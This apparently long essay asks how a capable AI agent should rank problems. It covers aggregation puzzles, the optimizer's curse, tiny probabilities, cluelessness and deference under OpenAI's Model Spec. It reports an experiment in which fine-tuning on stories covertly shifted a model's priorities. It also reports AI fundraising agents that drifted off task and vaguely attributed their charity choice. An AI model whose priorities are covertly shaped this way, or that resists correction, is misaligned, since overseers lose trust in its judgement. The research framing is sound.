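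Tomlin isn't troubled by results like this. He argues that "ought to be chosen over" needn't be transitive in the way that "better than" is, because the alternatives can change what a choice means to the people affected. He may be right, but an agent that uses such a rule can't rank its problems once and work down the list, since any grave problem that appears or disappears might change the order of the rest.

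Liao and Lim avoid this by using a fixed threshold. Harms above it, such as death, paralysis, a lost finger or a very bad case of flu, threaten what people need for a good life, and they can all be added together. Liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it and never count against anything above it. A headache may fall on either side, depending on its cause. Because the threshold doesn't move, adding or removing a problem can't change the order of two others above it.

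A fixed threshold still has to separate two harms that are almost equally bad, which was Schönherr's objection to Dorsey. Liao and Lim make a claim only about what to do, not about which outcome is worse, but it seems just as odd to help one person slightly above the threshold instead of a billion slightly below it. They also prefer a version on which an agent choosing between minor problems may solve either, so it could treat one person's graze and leave a million hangovers. This gives little guidance to an agent that has finished its grave problems and must choose among minor ones.

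### A year for one person or a minute for a million

In his argument from repetition, Parfit considers what happens when an agent follows such a rule many times. In a community of a million and one people, the agent can give one person an extra year of life or give each of the other million an extra minute. A minute seems trivial beside a year, so the agent gives the year. It then faces the same choice for each of the others in turn.

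By the end, each person has gained one year but missed a million extra minutes, which is about 1.9 years. Everybody would have lived longer if the agent had chosen the minutes every time. In a smaller community, with fewer than about 525,600 others (the number of minutes in a year), choosing the year would have been better for everyone.

Someone who makes such a choice only once can ignore the argument, because the choice isn't repeated for anyone else. An agent that made one every minute would finish the series in less than two years. Everyone it had helped could then object to its rule, including those who had most wanted the rule when their own year was at stake.

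Perhaps a series of acts can be bad even though each act is right. Giving someone one dose of a painkiller can be right even though giving fifty in fifty minutes would be wrong, but that is because each dose makes the next more dangerous. The comparison fails here because a year for one person is worth the same whether or not another person has had one.

A defender of limited aggregation does better to assess the whole series as a single choice. Each person then stands to gain either one extra year or 1.9 years, so nobody's claim is trivial and limited aggregation favours the minutes. This avoids making everyone worse off, but it makes the right choice depend on how many similar choices the agent expects to make. A passing stranger should give the year, while an agent that faces this choice every day perhaps should not.

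The argument is also weaker if most people never get a turn. If only 100 of the million need the year, the agent makes 100 choices, and everyone else misses 100 minutes. Those 100 people do far better than they would have with the minutes, so the rule isn't worse for everybody. But if people had to choose the rule before knowing who would be ill, each would be comparing a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining a year, worth about 53 minutes on average, with a certain 100 minutes. Anyone who only wanted the longest expected life would still choose the minutes.

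### When the large harm is only a risk

In practice an agent rarely chooses between a certain death and certain headaches. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses risk to give a shorter argument for his conclusion. He argues that one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death, since five would then die on average. He also argues that it is better for five million people to face that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for twenty-four hours. He concludes that one death is better than five million such headaches.

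Some defenders of limited aggregation would reject the first step. According to Tomlin, Michael Otsuka thinks we shouldn't add up many people's small risks of death against a certain serious harm to one person. But an agent that followed this view in Norcross's case would save one person and let an average of five die.

Lazar accepts that limited aggregation has to discount risks somehow. It is permissible to drive to a shop for snacks even though we might kill someone on the way, yet if enough people make such trips, somebody will die. He tests five ways of extending the view to risk, and says that advances in AI have increased the need for ethical theories precise enough to handle risk.

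The problem is acute for an agent that acts for a billion people at once. Suppose each of them has a headache, and a pill would cure it but carries a 1 in 10 million risk of death. Many people would reasonably take the pill. If all billion do, about 100 will die. An agent that considers each person's prospects should offer the pill, while one that compares the 100 deaths with the headaches should withhold it, against the wishes of those who want it.

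Refusing to discount risks by their probability would be worse, because the agent can almost always spend its next hour making somebody's death very slightly less likely. If any chance of preventing a death outranked any number of minor harms, the agent would never correct an error in a form, however many people used it.

But if the agent lets minor harms outweigh a small enough risk of a severe one, repeating that choice adds up to letting many minor harms outweigh a severe harm. Bentham's Bulldog, following the philosopher Michael Huemer, imagines choosing between sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe and taking a minuscule chance of preventing one torture. If sparing the toes is better here, it should be better in any number of distant galaxies. With enough galaxies, the agent has spared an enormous number of toes and allowed, on average, one torture. Someone who believes that no number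 of stubbed toes outweighs a torture can resist this only by holding that choices in other galaxies affect what the agent should do in this one.

### What people accept, and what might change their minds

The public seems to be divided too. In *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK about medical priorities. When choosing between equal-sized groups of patients, 44 per cent didn't always put the more severe condition first. Most of the other 56 per cent rejected the idea that small burdens can add up without limit, so fewer than 28 per cent of the whole sample both put severity first and accepted that idea.

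That is evidence against assuming that the public supports full aggregation. It doesn't show that most people hold limited aggregation, though, since so many didn't consistently put severity first even when numbers were equal. The Dutch government has considered a limited-aggregation rule, under which public funds would not have paid to treat conditions that deprive a patient of less than a tenth of a healthy year annually, however cheap the treatment or common the condition.

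*Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve 2018) offers two explanations for the belief that saving a life takes priority over relieving any number of minor ailments, one treating it as an error and the other as a moral insight. Voorhoeve suggests that better surveys and moral inquiry could help decide between them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the belief is an error, because people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. If we can't feel the difference between those numbers, our reaction to billions of headaches may be poor evidence of how bad they are.

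A useful survey would have people work through the totals, or tell them that the choice will come up a million times and that everyone will get a turn. If most people who refuse to add up small harms then changed their minds, the case for limited aggregation would be much weaker. If they didn't, it would be harder to attribute their refusal to difficulty grasping large numbers.

Supporters of full aggregation would stop somewhere in the chain only if they had a good reason. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog proposes as a reason that agony engages brain circuits that no amount of slight discomfort can trigger. Even if that is true of a single brain, it doesn't show that one person's pain just above the threshold matters more than a billion people's pain just below it. Norcross asks instead for a moral difference between headaches and speed limits that would make it right to trade lives for convenience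 on the roads but wrong to trade them for headache relief.

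## Whether estimates for the largest problems can be trusted

An agent needs to estimate how much good its work would do. It can test a fix to the faulty form by watching a few hundred people fill in the old and new versions, but for a catastrophe that has never happened, it has to multiply one guess by another. An agent that compares many such estimates and picks the largest will usually pick one that is too high.

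### The best-looking option

A reader of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this kind of error with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label and holds 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are rough estimates ranging from 36 to 60, but each of those boxes holds 45. Anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets 45 coins instead of the 50 in the exactly labelled box. The rough labels are unbiased, since each was as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the nine probably has a large upward error.

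*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose every option is really worth 0 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average with three options and about 2 with thirty. The expected shortfall is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

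Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what the agent expected before it saw the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × s² / (s² + e²),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and e is the standard deviation of the error. The larger the error, the closer the result is to m.

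Suppose an hour of work on a typical problem does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. The agent estimates that an hour on a minor problem would do 3 units, with an error of 0.5, and that an hour on a vast problem would do 10, with an error of 5. The corrected figures are

minor problem: 1 + 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.6
vast problem: 1 + 9 × 1/(1 + 25) ≈ 1.35.

The minor problem now comes first. There is still about one chance in eight that the vast problem is actually better, but on this evidence the agent shouldn't choose it. If the error were 2 instead of 5, the vast problem would rise to 2.8 and return to first place. Six independent estimates that averaged 10 would do about the same, because averaging them would cut the error to about 2.

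If both estimates were equally uncertain, the correction would lower them without changing their order. So it counts against vast problems only because they are harder to estimate. In a simulation in *The best cause will disappoint you*, speculative projects were just as good on average as well-understood ones, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. An agent that chose the project with the highest estimate picked a speculative one 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate. However, the simulation assumes that speculative projects are no better on average, which people who work on existential risk deny.

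GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) makes the stronger claim that people can rarely calculate the right correction formally, and that most attempts to be conservative don't lower rough estimates nearly enough. Karnofsky, who wrote it, prefers to look at a decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of the uncertain ones. Under this approach, a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty counts for no more than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

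Karnofsky supports this by pointing out that successful forecasters combine several models. But a reader of *The best cause will disappoint you* objects that forecasters combine predictions, not decisions. If an agent gives 10 per cent weight to the claim that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another, and 90 per cent to the view that the two are equally promising, the average ratio is still about 10,000. The agent needs some other justification for limiting how much an extreme claim affects its choice.

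### When a few problems really are exceptional

The prior in the example almost rules out problems worth 10 units an hour, which would be nine standard deviations above the mean. Someone who thinks a few problems are enormously more valuable than the rest should use a different prior. Suppose 99 problems in 100 follow the original prior, but one in 100 is exceptional and comes from a distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the corrected value of an estimate with an error of 5.

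| Estimate | Original prior | Prior with exceptional problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.73 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 37.7 |

With the original prior, even an estimate of 40 doesn't beat the minor problem's 2.6, but with the new prior it wins easily. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) uses a mixture of this kind for tests in which a company shows different users different versions of something, such as a web page. The mixture shrinks small measured effects heavily towards zero and large ones much less.

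The new prior makes little difference to the estimate of 10, because an error of 5 could easily produce that estimate for an ordinary problem. About one problem in seven would have to be exceptional for the vast problem to rank first again.

The errors in the estimates may also be exceptionally large. In the discussion of *How much do you believe your results*, one reader argues that if the best projects are ten standard deviations better than average, ordinary errors hardly matter. The author replies that we don't know how large the errors are, and that they may grow with the effect we are trying to measure. Suppose one estimate in ten has an error of 50 instead of 5, and the agent can't tell which. The adjusted value of an estimate of 40 then falls from 37.7 to about 2.8, because the estimate is about twenty times as likely to be a very bad estimate of an ordinary problem as a good estimate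 of an exceptional one.

An agent that works on vast problems has to know how often its estimation methods go badly wrong. For medical trials, it can check old estimates against later results, but nobody has such a record for preventing human extinction.

### Pascal's mugging

Even a correct estimate can lead to a strange choice if it combines a tiny probability with an enormous value. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a huge reward tomorrow. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he can deliver. If your wallet is worth 100 units to you and he promises 10¹⁵, the expected value of the reward is 1,000 units, so by expected value you should hand over the wallet. If you think he is even less likely to deliver, he can offset that by promising a larger reward.

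One reply to the mugger is that larger promises are less believable. If doubling the promise halves the chance that he will keep it, the expected value never grows. But if the chance falls more slowly than that, some promise will be large enough to justify giving him what he asks for. An agent whose prior allows for problems of any size may therefore be vulnerable to the mugger too.

Work on existential risk doesn't necessarily rely on very small probabilities, as paying the mugger does. In the earlier example, 1,000 hours of work lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Wearing a seat belt is sensible even though the chance of dying in any one car journey is much smaller than that. But some arguments for working on the far future do multiply very small probabilities by numbers like 10³⁶, and it is reasonable to ask whether an agent should follow them.

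### The devil's ticket

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of gambles that are each hard to refuse. You will die tonight unless you use a ticket that gives you one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap gives you ten times as many years for a 0.1 per cent cut in the probability, which seems an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so you will almost certainly die tonight.

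An agent that maximises the expected number of years accepts every swap, since each multiplies the expected number by 9.99. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that accept such long shots "reckless". A "timid" theory refuses at some point, however large the next prize is. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible, but prove that every theory must be one or the other unless it rejects transitivity, the principle behind Norcross's chain from one death to ten billion headaches.

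Timidity is easiest to defend if there is a limit to how good a life can be. Suppose x more years are worth x/(x + 1,000), which approaches but never reaches 1. You would then accept six swaps, leaving you with a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years, and refuse the seventh however many years you could gain. That seems sensible for one person's life, but it is harder to believe that saving lives becomes less valuable once you have saved enough.

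Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity using a raffle that gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the prize rises to 10,000 lives, except that one winning ticket in a hundred saves only 999. This is surely better, because a winner almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and reducing the prize on the same faulty tickets by one life, there is a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the faulty tickets save nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, even though every change seemed to be an improvement.

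A timid agent may also have to care about things it can't affect. If total value has an upper limit, ending extreme poverty might be almost worthless just because things went very well in distant galaxies long ago. In another case, an option that would create a trillion times as many good lives, and is a trillion times as likely to succeed, needn't be better than the alternative, because of people who may exist in another galaxy whatever the agent does.

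The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson uses a related argument to defend following expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, calls this view "fanaticism" and defines it as the claim that, however good an outcome is, a minuscule chance of some far greater good would be better. Wilkinson's "Indology argument" is that someone who rejects fanaticism might need to study ancient India before choosing between gambles today, because the amount of good in the past could affect which gamble is best. They might even know that they would take a particular gamble whatever they learnt, and yet have to refuse it until they had done the research.

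But a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however tiny, to any finite good, so it might abandon the disease and the catastrophe to look for ways to produce infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even an agent unsure whether recklessness is right has to act recklessly if it gives recklessness any credence at all and deals with moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility.

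### Ignoring very small probabilities

Perhaps an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, this protects the agent from Pascal's mugging.

The simplest version, in which the agent ignores every outcome with a tiny probability, fails because what counts as one outcome depends on how finely we describe it. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a one in two chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If the agent ignores them all, it won't care whether it gets the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, though they don't endorse it, in which the agent ignores only the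 very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties.

Any cut-off also separates probabilities that are almost the same. If it is one in a million, a prize with a probability of 1.01 in a million counts in full, while one with a probability of 0.99 in a million is ignored. And if the prizes grow without limit, you would still accept about 13,800 of the devil's swaps before the probability fell below the cut-off, and you would almost certainly die that night.

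A highly capable agent would make so many choices that the small risks it ignores could add up. If it ignores a one-in-ten-million risk of disaster ten million times, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. It could avoid this by applying its cut-off for ignoring risks to the whole series of choices, but it would then have to decide which choices to group together.

The same difficulty arises with the catastrophe. One hour of work lowers the risk by only one in ten million, but 1,000 hours lower it by one in 10,000. With a cut-off of one in a million, the agent would reject each hour considered alone but accept the whole project. The result also depends on which probability the cut-off applies to. A 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is far above it, even if the chance that the agent's next hour will prevent the catastrophe is below it. A cut-off therefore doesn't settle whether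 to put the largest risks first, and it has most of the drawbacks of timidity.

### When nobody knows which way the effects go

In the cases so far, the agent at least knew that its work would do more good than harm. In 2016, Hilary Greaves argued that the long-run effects of an action can be so hard to foresee that we don't know whether they are good or bad overall. Helping someone across the road delays a few drivers, which could change which children they later conceive, and so all of later history. Greaves thinks we can set such effects aside when we have no more reason to expect them to be good than bad.

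The case is harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Bednets save children, who grow up, work and have families. This might make their country richer and more stable, or put pressure on its resources, and either could affect the world for centuries. Assuming that these effects exactly cancel would be as arbitrary as any other guess.

One way to represent this is to give the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one. It prefers one action to another only if that action has the higher expected value on all of them. Suppose $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives soon, and the long-run effects are worth between −50 and +50 lives, depending on the distribution. The total is then between −49.975 and +50.025, so the agent can't say whether to buy the nets, and it still couldn't if they worked ten times as well.

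This applies to large problems too. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), a post about an essay competition on cluelessness, quotes one of the judges, Jesse Clifton, who gives the example of working for a relatively responsible AI company. That might be the best choice under one probability distribution but terrible under another, which favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development.

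### Bracketing

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) tries to justify the common-sense response of setting aside the consequences one is clueless about. It describes two ways to do this. In "bottom-up" bracketing, the agent considers each person separately, ignores those for whom it can't tell which option is better, and chooses what is best for the rest. In "top-down" bracketing, it looks for the largest groups of people for whom it can tell which option is better overall, and chooses what is best for them.

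The two can conflict. Suppose opening a sluice will send water to one of two farms, and the agent has no idea which. The farmer who gets the water gains 12 units, the other loses 8, and the sluice keeper loses 1.

| | Water goes east | Water goes west |
|---|---|---|
| East farmer | +12 | −8 |
| West farmer | −8 | +12 |
| Sluice keeper | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +3 | +3 |

The agent can't tell whether opening the sluice would be good for either farmer, so with bottom-up bracketing it considers only the keeper and leaves the sluice shut. With top-down bracketing it considers all three people together and opens it. Leaving it shut is worse for the three people in total, wherever the water would have gone, and this is a serious objection to bottom-up bracketing.

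Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to improve the far future. If the agent is clueless about how its work affects people who will live in a thousand years, it leaves those people out of the calculation but still counts the child who sleeps under a bednet. Bracketing can also favour smaller problems. With 10 billion units at stake, work on the catastrophe was worth 1,000 units an hour. If only 10 million of those units belong to people alive today, and the agent sets the rest aside, the work is worth 1 unit an hour and the form comes first again.

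However, a catastrophe this century would kill people alive today, so bracketing doesn't remove the case for preventing it. If 100 million units were at stake for people alive today, work on the catastrophe would be worth as much as work on the form.

Bracketing can also produce cycles, where the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Kollin and colleagues reply that a version of bracketing for sequences of choices avoids "value pumps", in which an agent makes a series of trades that leaves it worse off. This deals with the worst consequence, but an agent with cyclic preferences still can't rank its problems in a single order.

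One of the 76 essays in Aldred and Tremlett's competition defended the bottom-up version on the grounds that our reasons to help come from particular people. On this view, the sluice keeper's complaint shouldn't be outweighed by a total when neither farmer can say which option is better for them. Andreas Mogensen, another judge, replied that the answer may depend on how we identify people. In the sluice example, we could call whoever gets the water "Lucky" and the other farmer "Unlucky". Opening the sluice then certainly makes Lucky 12 units better off and Unlucky 8 units worse off. The agent is no longer clueless about anyone, so it adds up all three effects and opens the sluice.

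The remaining judge, Anthony DiGiovanni, was impressed by the essay but doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing will tell anyone what to do. He points out that giving to a bednet charity seems to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that we are clueless about whether the good outweighs the bad. His doubt is a significant concession because he and Clifton both helped write the original paper. The case for small, near problems is therefore weaker than it first appears.

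Other entrants tried to show that an agent can compare options without bracketing. Elliott Thornley, who won, argued that it can at least rule some out. Suppose action A is worth 10 units if one theory is right and nothing if another is, B is the reverse, and C is worth 4 either way. Neither A nor B beats C under both theories, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because its expected value is 5 whichever theory is right. So the agent shouldn't choose C. Clifton replied that being best under one probability distribution is a very weak reason to choose A or B.

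Magnus Vinding proposed measuring how strongly the evidence favours one action, for example by dividing the gap between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If A is worth between −10 and 30 units and B between −5 and 5, the result is 10/25 = 0.4 in favour of A. With this measure, a clear answer doesn't suddenly become no answer because a single distribution gives a different ranking. But an agent that has no idea where its ranges should end can't calculate the midpoints either, which was Clifton's main worry.

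The judges said that none of the winning essays had significantly changed their minds.

### What better prediction would change

A more capable agent should make smaller errors, which would reduce the optimizer's curse. But it may also compare more options. If it considers thirty instead of three, it has to cut its errors by more than half to keep the expected disappointment the same. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* disagree about how much a superintelligence would suffer from the problem. One reader hopes it would suffer less than people do. Another expects the problem to be about as serious, because the universe will always be more complicated than any model of it, and a mind probably can't fully model itself.

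Both could be right, since an agent that can estimate today's problems accurately may go on to harder ones. Either way, it can use some of its extra ability to check the highest estimate before acting on it, because an overestimate is most likely there and does the most damage.

Better prediction would also reduce cluelessness. If the agent could narrow the long-run effects of $100 spent on bednets to between −0.01 and +0.03 lives, the 0.025 lives saved soon would make the total positive. But some of the uncertainty would probably remain, because small disturbances can grow, as they do in the weather, and because the future depends on choices that other people and equally capable agents haven't made yet.

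Accurate forecasts don't settle what to do about tiny probabilities. The devil's customer knows the exact probability and prize at every step, and still has to decide when to stop. An agent might discover that a supposed one in a trillion chance is really zero, which would settle the question, but it might also confirm the figure. Two agents with the same perfect forecasts could then disagree about whether to spend the next two hours on the form or on a one in a trillion chance of saving everyone who will ever live.

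## Who should set the ranking

Two agents can have the same forecasts and still disagree about how to spend the next two hours, and more evidence won't settle whose ranking to follow. Someone with a free Saturday can decide for herself, but a charity, a government or an AI system acts on behalf of other people, who may disagree with it and with each other. It could use its own judgement, follow the instructions of the people it serves, or adopt a procedure that gives some weight to everyone affected.

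### Two AI fundraisers

Letting the agent decide makes sense only if its judgement is good. A project called the AI Village gives some idea of what AI agents choose when they can pick a cause. In 2025 its organisers gave four agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, their own computers and a shared chat room. They asked the agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

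The four agents chose Helen Keller International after a short discussion of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness figures, according to a summary written by another AI model for AI Digest, the organisation behind the project. One agent noted that the charity could save a life for $3,500 by providing vitamin A. They later added Malaria Consortium because some donors in the European Union couldn't give to charities based in the United States. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for Malaria Consortium, a total of $1,984.

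The agents mostly borrowed a ranking from GiveWell, which specialises in global health, and picked a charity that saves lives cheaply. They were much worse at ranking their own tasks. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they often spent their time on documents and progress trackers, and that visitors to the chat easily distracted them from fundraising. One agent made a computer game for a visitor and another gave maths lessons in Spanish.

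The organisers repeated the experiment in April 2026 with newer models. In their opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), they recommended a charity that was "widely known and recognizable". The agents chose Doctors Without Borders and raised $510 from 17 donors. In a post asking for donations, one of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called this one of the highest-impact uses of charitable money. It credited the judgement to "EA-aligned analysis" (EA stands for effective altruism) but did not say whose.

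It isn't clear how many agents made the choice. *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, posted by an agent under the name gemini-3-1-pro, describes a team of twelve. But the organisers had told the agents in a second chat room not to take part, to keep the team about the size of the 2025 one, and two more joined only near the end.

The smaller total doesn't show that the second choice was worse. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes it mainly to a smaller audience, since the chat no longer admitted human visitors and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents also promoted the project mostly to other AI systems. Because their goal was to raise money, they had a reason to pick a charity that donors already knew, whatever problem they thought was most important.

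### Ten per cent from 241 models

Neither team chose to raise money for reducing existential risk. Yet *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median estimate of 10 per cent from 241 language models asked how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.

That is a hundred times the 0.1 per cent that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. If all of that risk fell in this century and their other assumptions held, $100 spent on AI safety would save about 10,000 lives, even on their smallest estimate of the future's size. The same $100 spent on vitamin A, at $3,500 a life, would save about 0.03 lives. An agent that believed all this and maximised expected value would choose AI safety.

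The contrast is only suggestive, though. The fundraisers involved a handful of models, some much older than most in the survey. Nobody asked the agents how dangerous AI was, and Kauk didn't ask the models where to send money. A model could, without contradiction, put the risk at 10 per cent and think that another $2,000 would do nothing to lower it. The organisers also advised the 2026 agents to pick a famous charity. A fairer test would ask the same model to estimate the risk and to divide $1,000 between causes, then repeat the questions in the opposite order.

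The models' agreement isn't much evidence that the figure is right either. The middle 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while the same range for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the question in an earlier survey was 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk doubts that the models' answers were independent, because the models probably learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations.

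If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n of them is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 241 models and an invented correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. An agent that consulted all of them would learn little more than it would from asking one.

Some of the variation may be informative. A typical estimate rose from 7 per cent for the cheapest models to about 13 per cent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. This may be because the more capable models are better at judging what AI can do, or just because they were trained on more of what people have written about it. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates.

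### Reasons or products of training?

An agent's priorities might come from arguments it has weighed or from accidents in its training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that helps to separate the two. Researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters. In each story, one character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today while, for example, wearing a university sweatshirt or drinking from a university cup.

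In one set of stories, characters linked to elite universities such as Yale argued for the future, and characters linked to less prestigious ones such as Wichita State argued for the present. A second set reversed this, and a third assigned the universities at random. The researchers then asked the model open questions about moral priorities and had it choose between fictional charities.

| Further training | Open answers that favoured the future | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
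|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters argue for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters argue for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% |

A strange origin doesn't make a belief false. A woman may care about malaria because she grew up near a swamp, and that doesn't weaken the case for bednets. But we should trust her ranking less if a different logo on somebody's cup would have changed it. Both sides argued their case in every set of stories, and the sets differed in which side had the prestigious universities. So the difference between the last two rows doesn't look like a response to better reasons.

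The second row is also odd, because training with the universities assigned at random hardly changed the model's stated moral priorities, but made it more than four times as likely to choose the future-focused charity. If one model's choices can change this much while its stated priorities hardly change, it isn't surprising that different models would estimate a large risk in a survey and raise money for something else.

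Training can also affect which jobs an agent prefers. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helper's body language suggested either pleasure or reluctance about spreadsheets, though the helper never mentioned the feeling and always gave good advice. When the model then had to choose between working on a spreadsheet and giving someone emotional support, it chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time after the stories suggesting pleasure and 16 per cent after those suggesting reluctance. A highly capable agent might therefore neglect faulty forms merely because its training gave it a preference for other work.

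The stories were artificial and mentioned the university objects five to eight times each. The effects were much weaker in a test that mixed the stories into the kind of text models normally train on. The experiments show that an agent's sincere-sounding arguments for a ranking are poor evidence of where the ranking came from, though they don't show that any assistant in use got its priorities this way. People have the same weakness, but one person doesn't usually act for millions of others at once.

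An agent could test its ranking by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as who makes an argument, and seeing whether the ranking changes. If it does, other people have a good reason not to hand the decision over to the agent, though a ranking that stays the same could still be wrong.

### What OpenAI tells its models

AI companies don't currently leave the ranking to the model. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

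OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, is fairly restrictive about large problems. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but the company doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If someone asks for help with a tax form, a model that follows this approach should help, even if it thinks its time would do more good in pandemic research. It can work on pandemics when someone asks it to.

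The agent doesn't have to take every instruction literally. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. If a user wants to compare job offers, for example, the agent may do much of the ranking itself, based on its memory that she prefers predictable hours, provided that it tells her so and lets her correct it.

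*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or "what future society should choose", substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has made. It should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and say so when it disagrees.

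CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the guidelines. CNA also compares the guidelines with the constitution that Anthropic uses for Claude. According to Zvi, OpenAI's document relies more on rules of action and Anthropic's more on character, so an agent following Anthropic's might have to work out more of the answer for itself.

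### Should the agent defer?

Much of the case for deference is that people know things about their own lives that the agent doesn't. A user may spend an hour choosing a font for a funeral notice, and only she knows why it matters. Deference also limits the damage if training has given the agent strange priorities, because people can notice a bad result and give a different instruction. And it leaves people free to solve their own problems.

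A person's instructions can conflict. Zvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should remind her of the earlier instruction, but order the cake if she says she still wants it. Zvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. The model has to prioritize one of the two instructions, though both come from the person it is supposed to obey.

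A more serious difficulty is that an agent that does what each person asks may leave them all worse off than if it had worked on a shared problem. Suppose ten neighbours can each direct one hour of the agent's time. An hour spent on a neighbour's own fence is worth 3 units to that neighbour, and an hour spent on a flood defence is worth 1 unit to each of the ten. Each neighbour does better by asking for the fence, whatever the others do, so the agent mends ten fences and each neighbour gains 3 units. If it had spent all ten hours on the flood defence, each would have gained 10.

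None of the neighbours is being foolish, and the agent has followed every instruction. It could tell them about the problem and offer to work on the flood defence if they all agree. That respects their wishes better than mending the fences without comment or building the defence against their instructions, but asking for everyone's agreement is already a kind of collective decision-making.

Deference also leaves out people who can't give instructions. People who will be born in 2200 can't instruct an agent today, and many people alive now can't afford to use one. If the agent's hours are scarce, the people who pay for them will effectively choose which problems it solves.

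Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, about the 2025 version of the spec, observes that OpenAI had moved all the rules inside its hierarchy of instructions, so whoever held the top level could change the rest. Under that arrangement, an obedient agent is only as good as the people at the top. It might refuse a user's terrible request but carry it out if the instruction came from them. An agent with its own firm priorities would be harder to misuse in this way, but also harder to correct if those priorities were wrong.

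OpenAI accepts that no one person or institution should decide how AI behaves for everyone. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the existing Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. The survey gives more people a say, although OpenAI still chose the questions and decided which changes to adopt.

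### Dividing the budget between outlooks

A more formal way to give weight to different views is worldview diversification, which Holden Karnofsky set out in 2016 for Open Philanthropy. A worldview is a set of connected beliefs about what matters and what works. The agent sets aside a share of its resources for each worldview it finds plausible, rather than devoting them all to the best one. It then spends each share on whatever is best according to that worldview.

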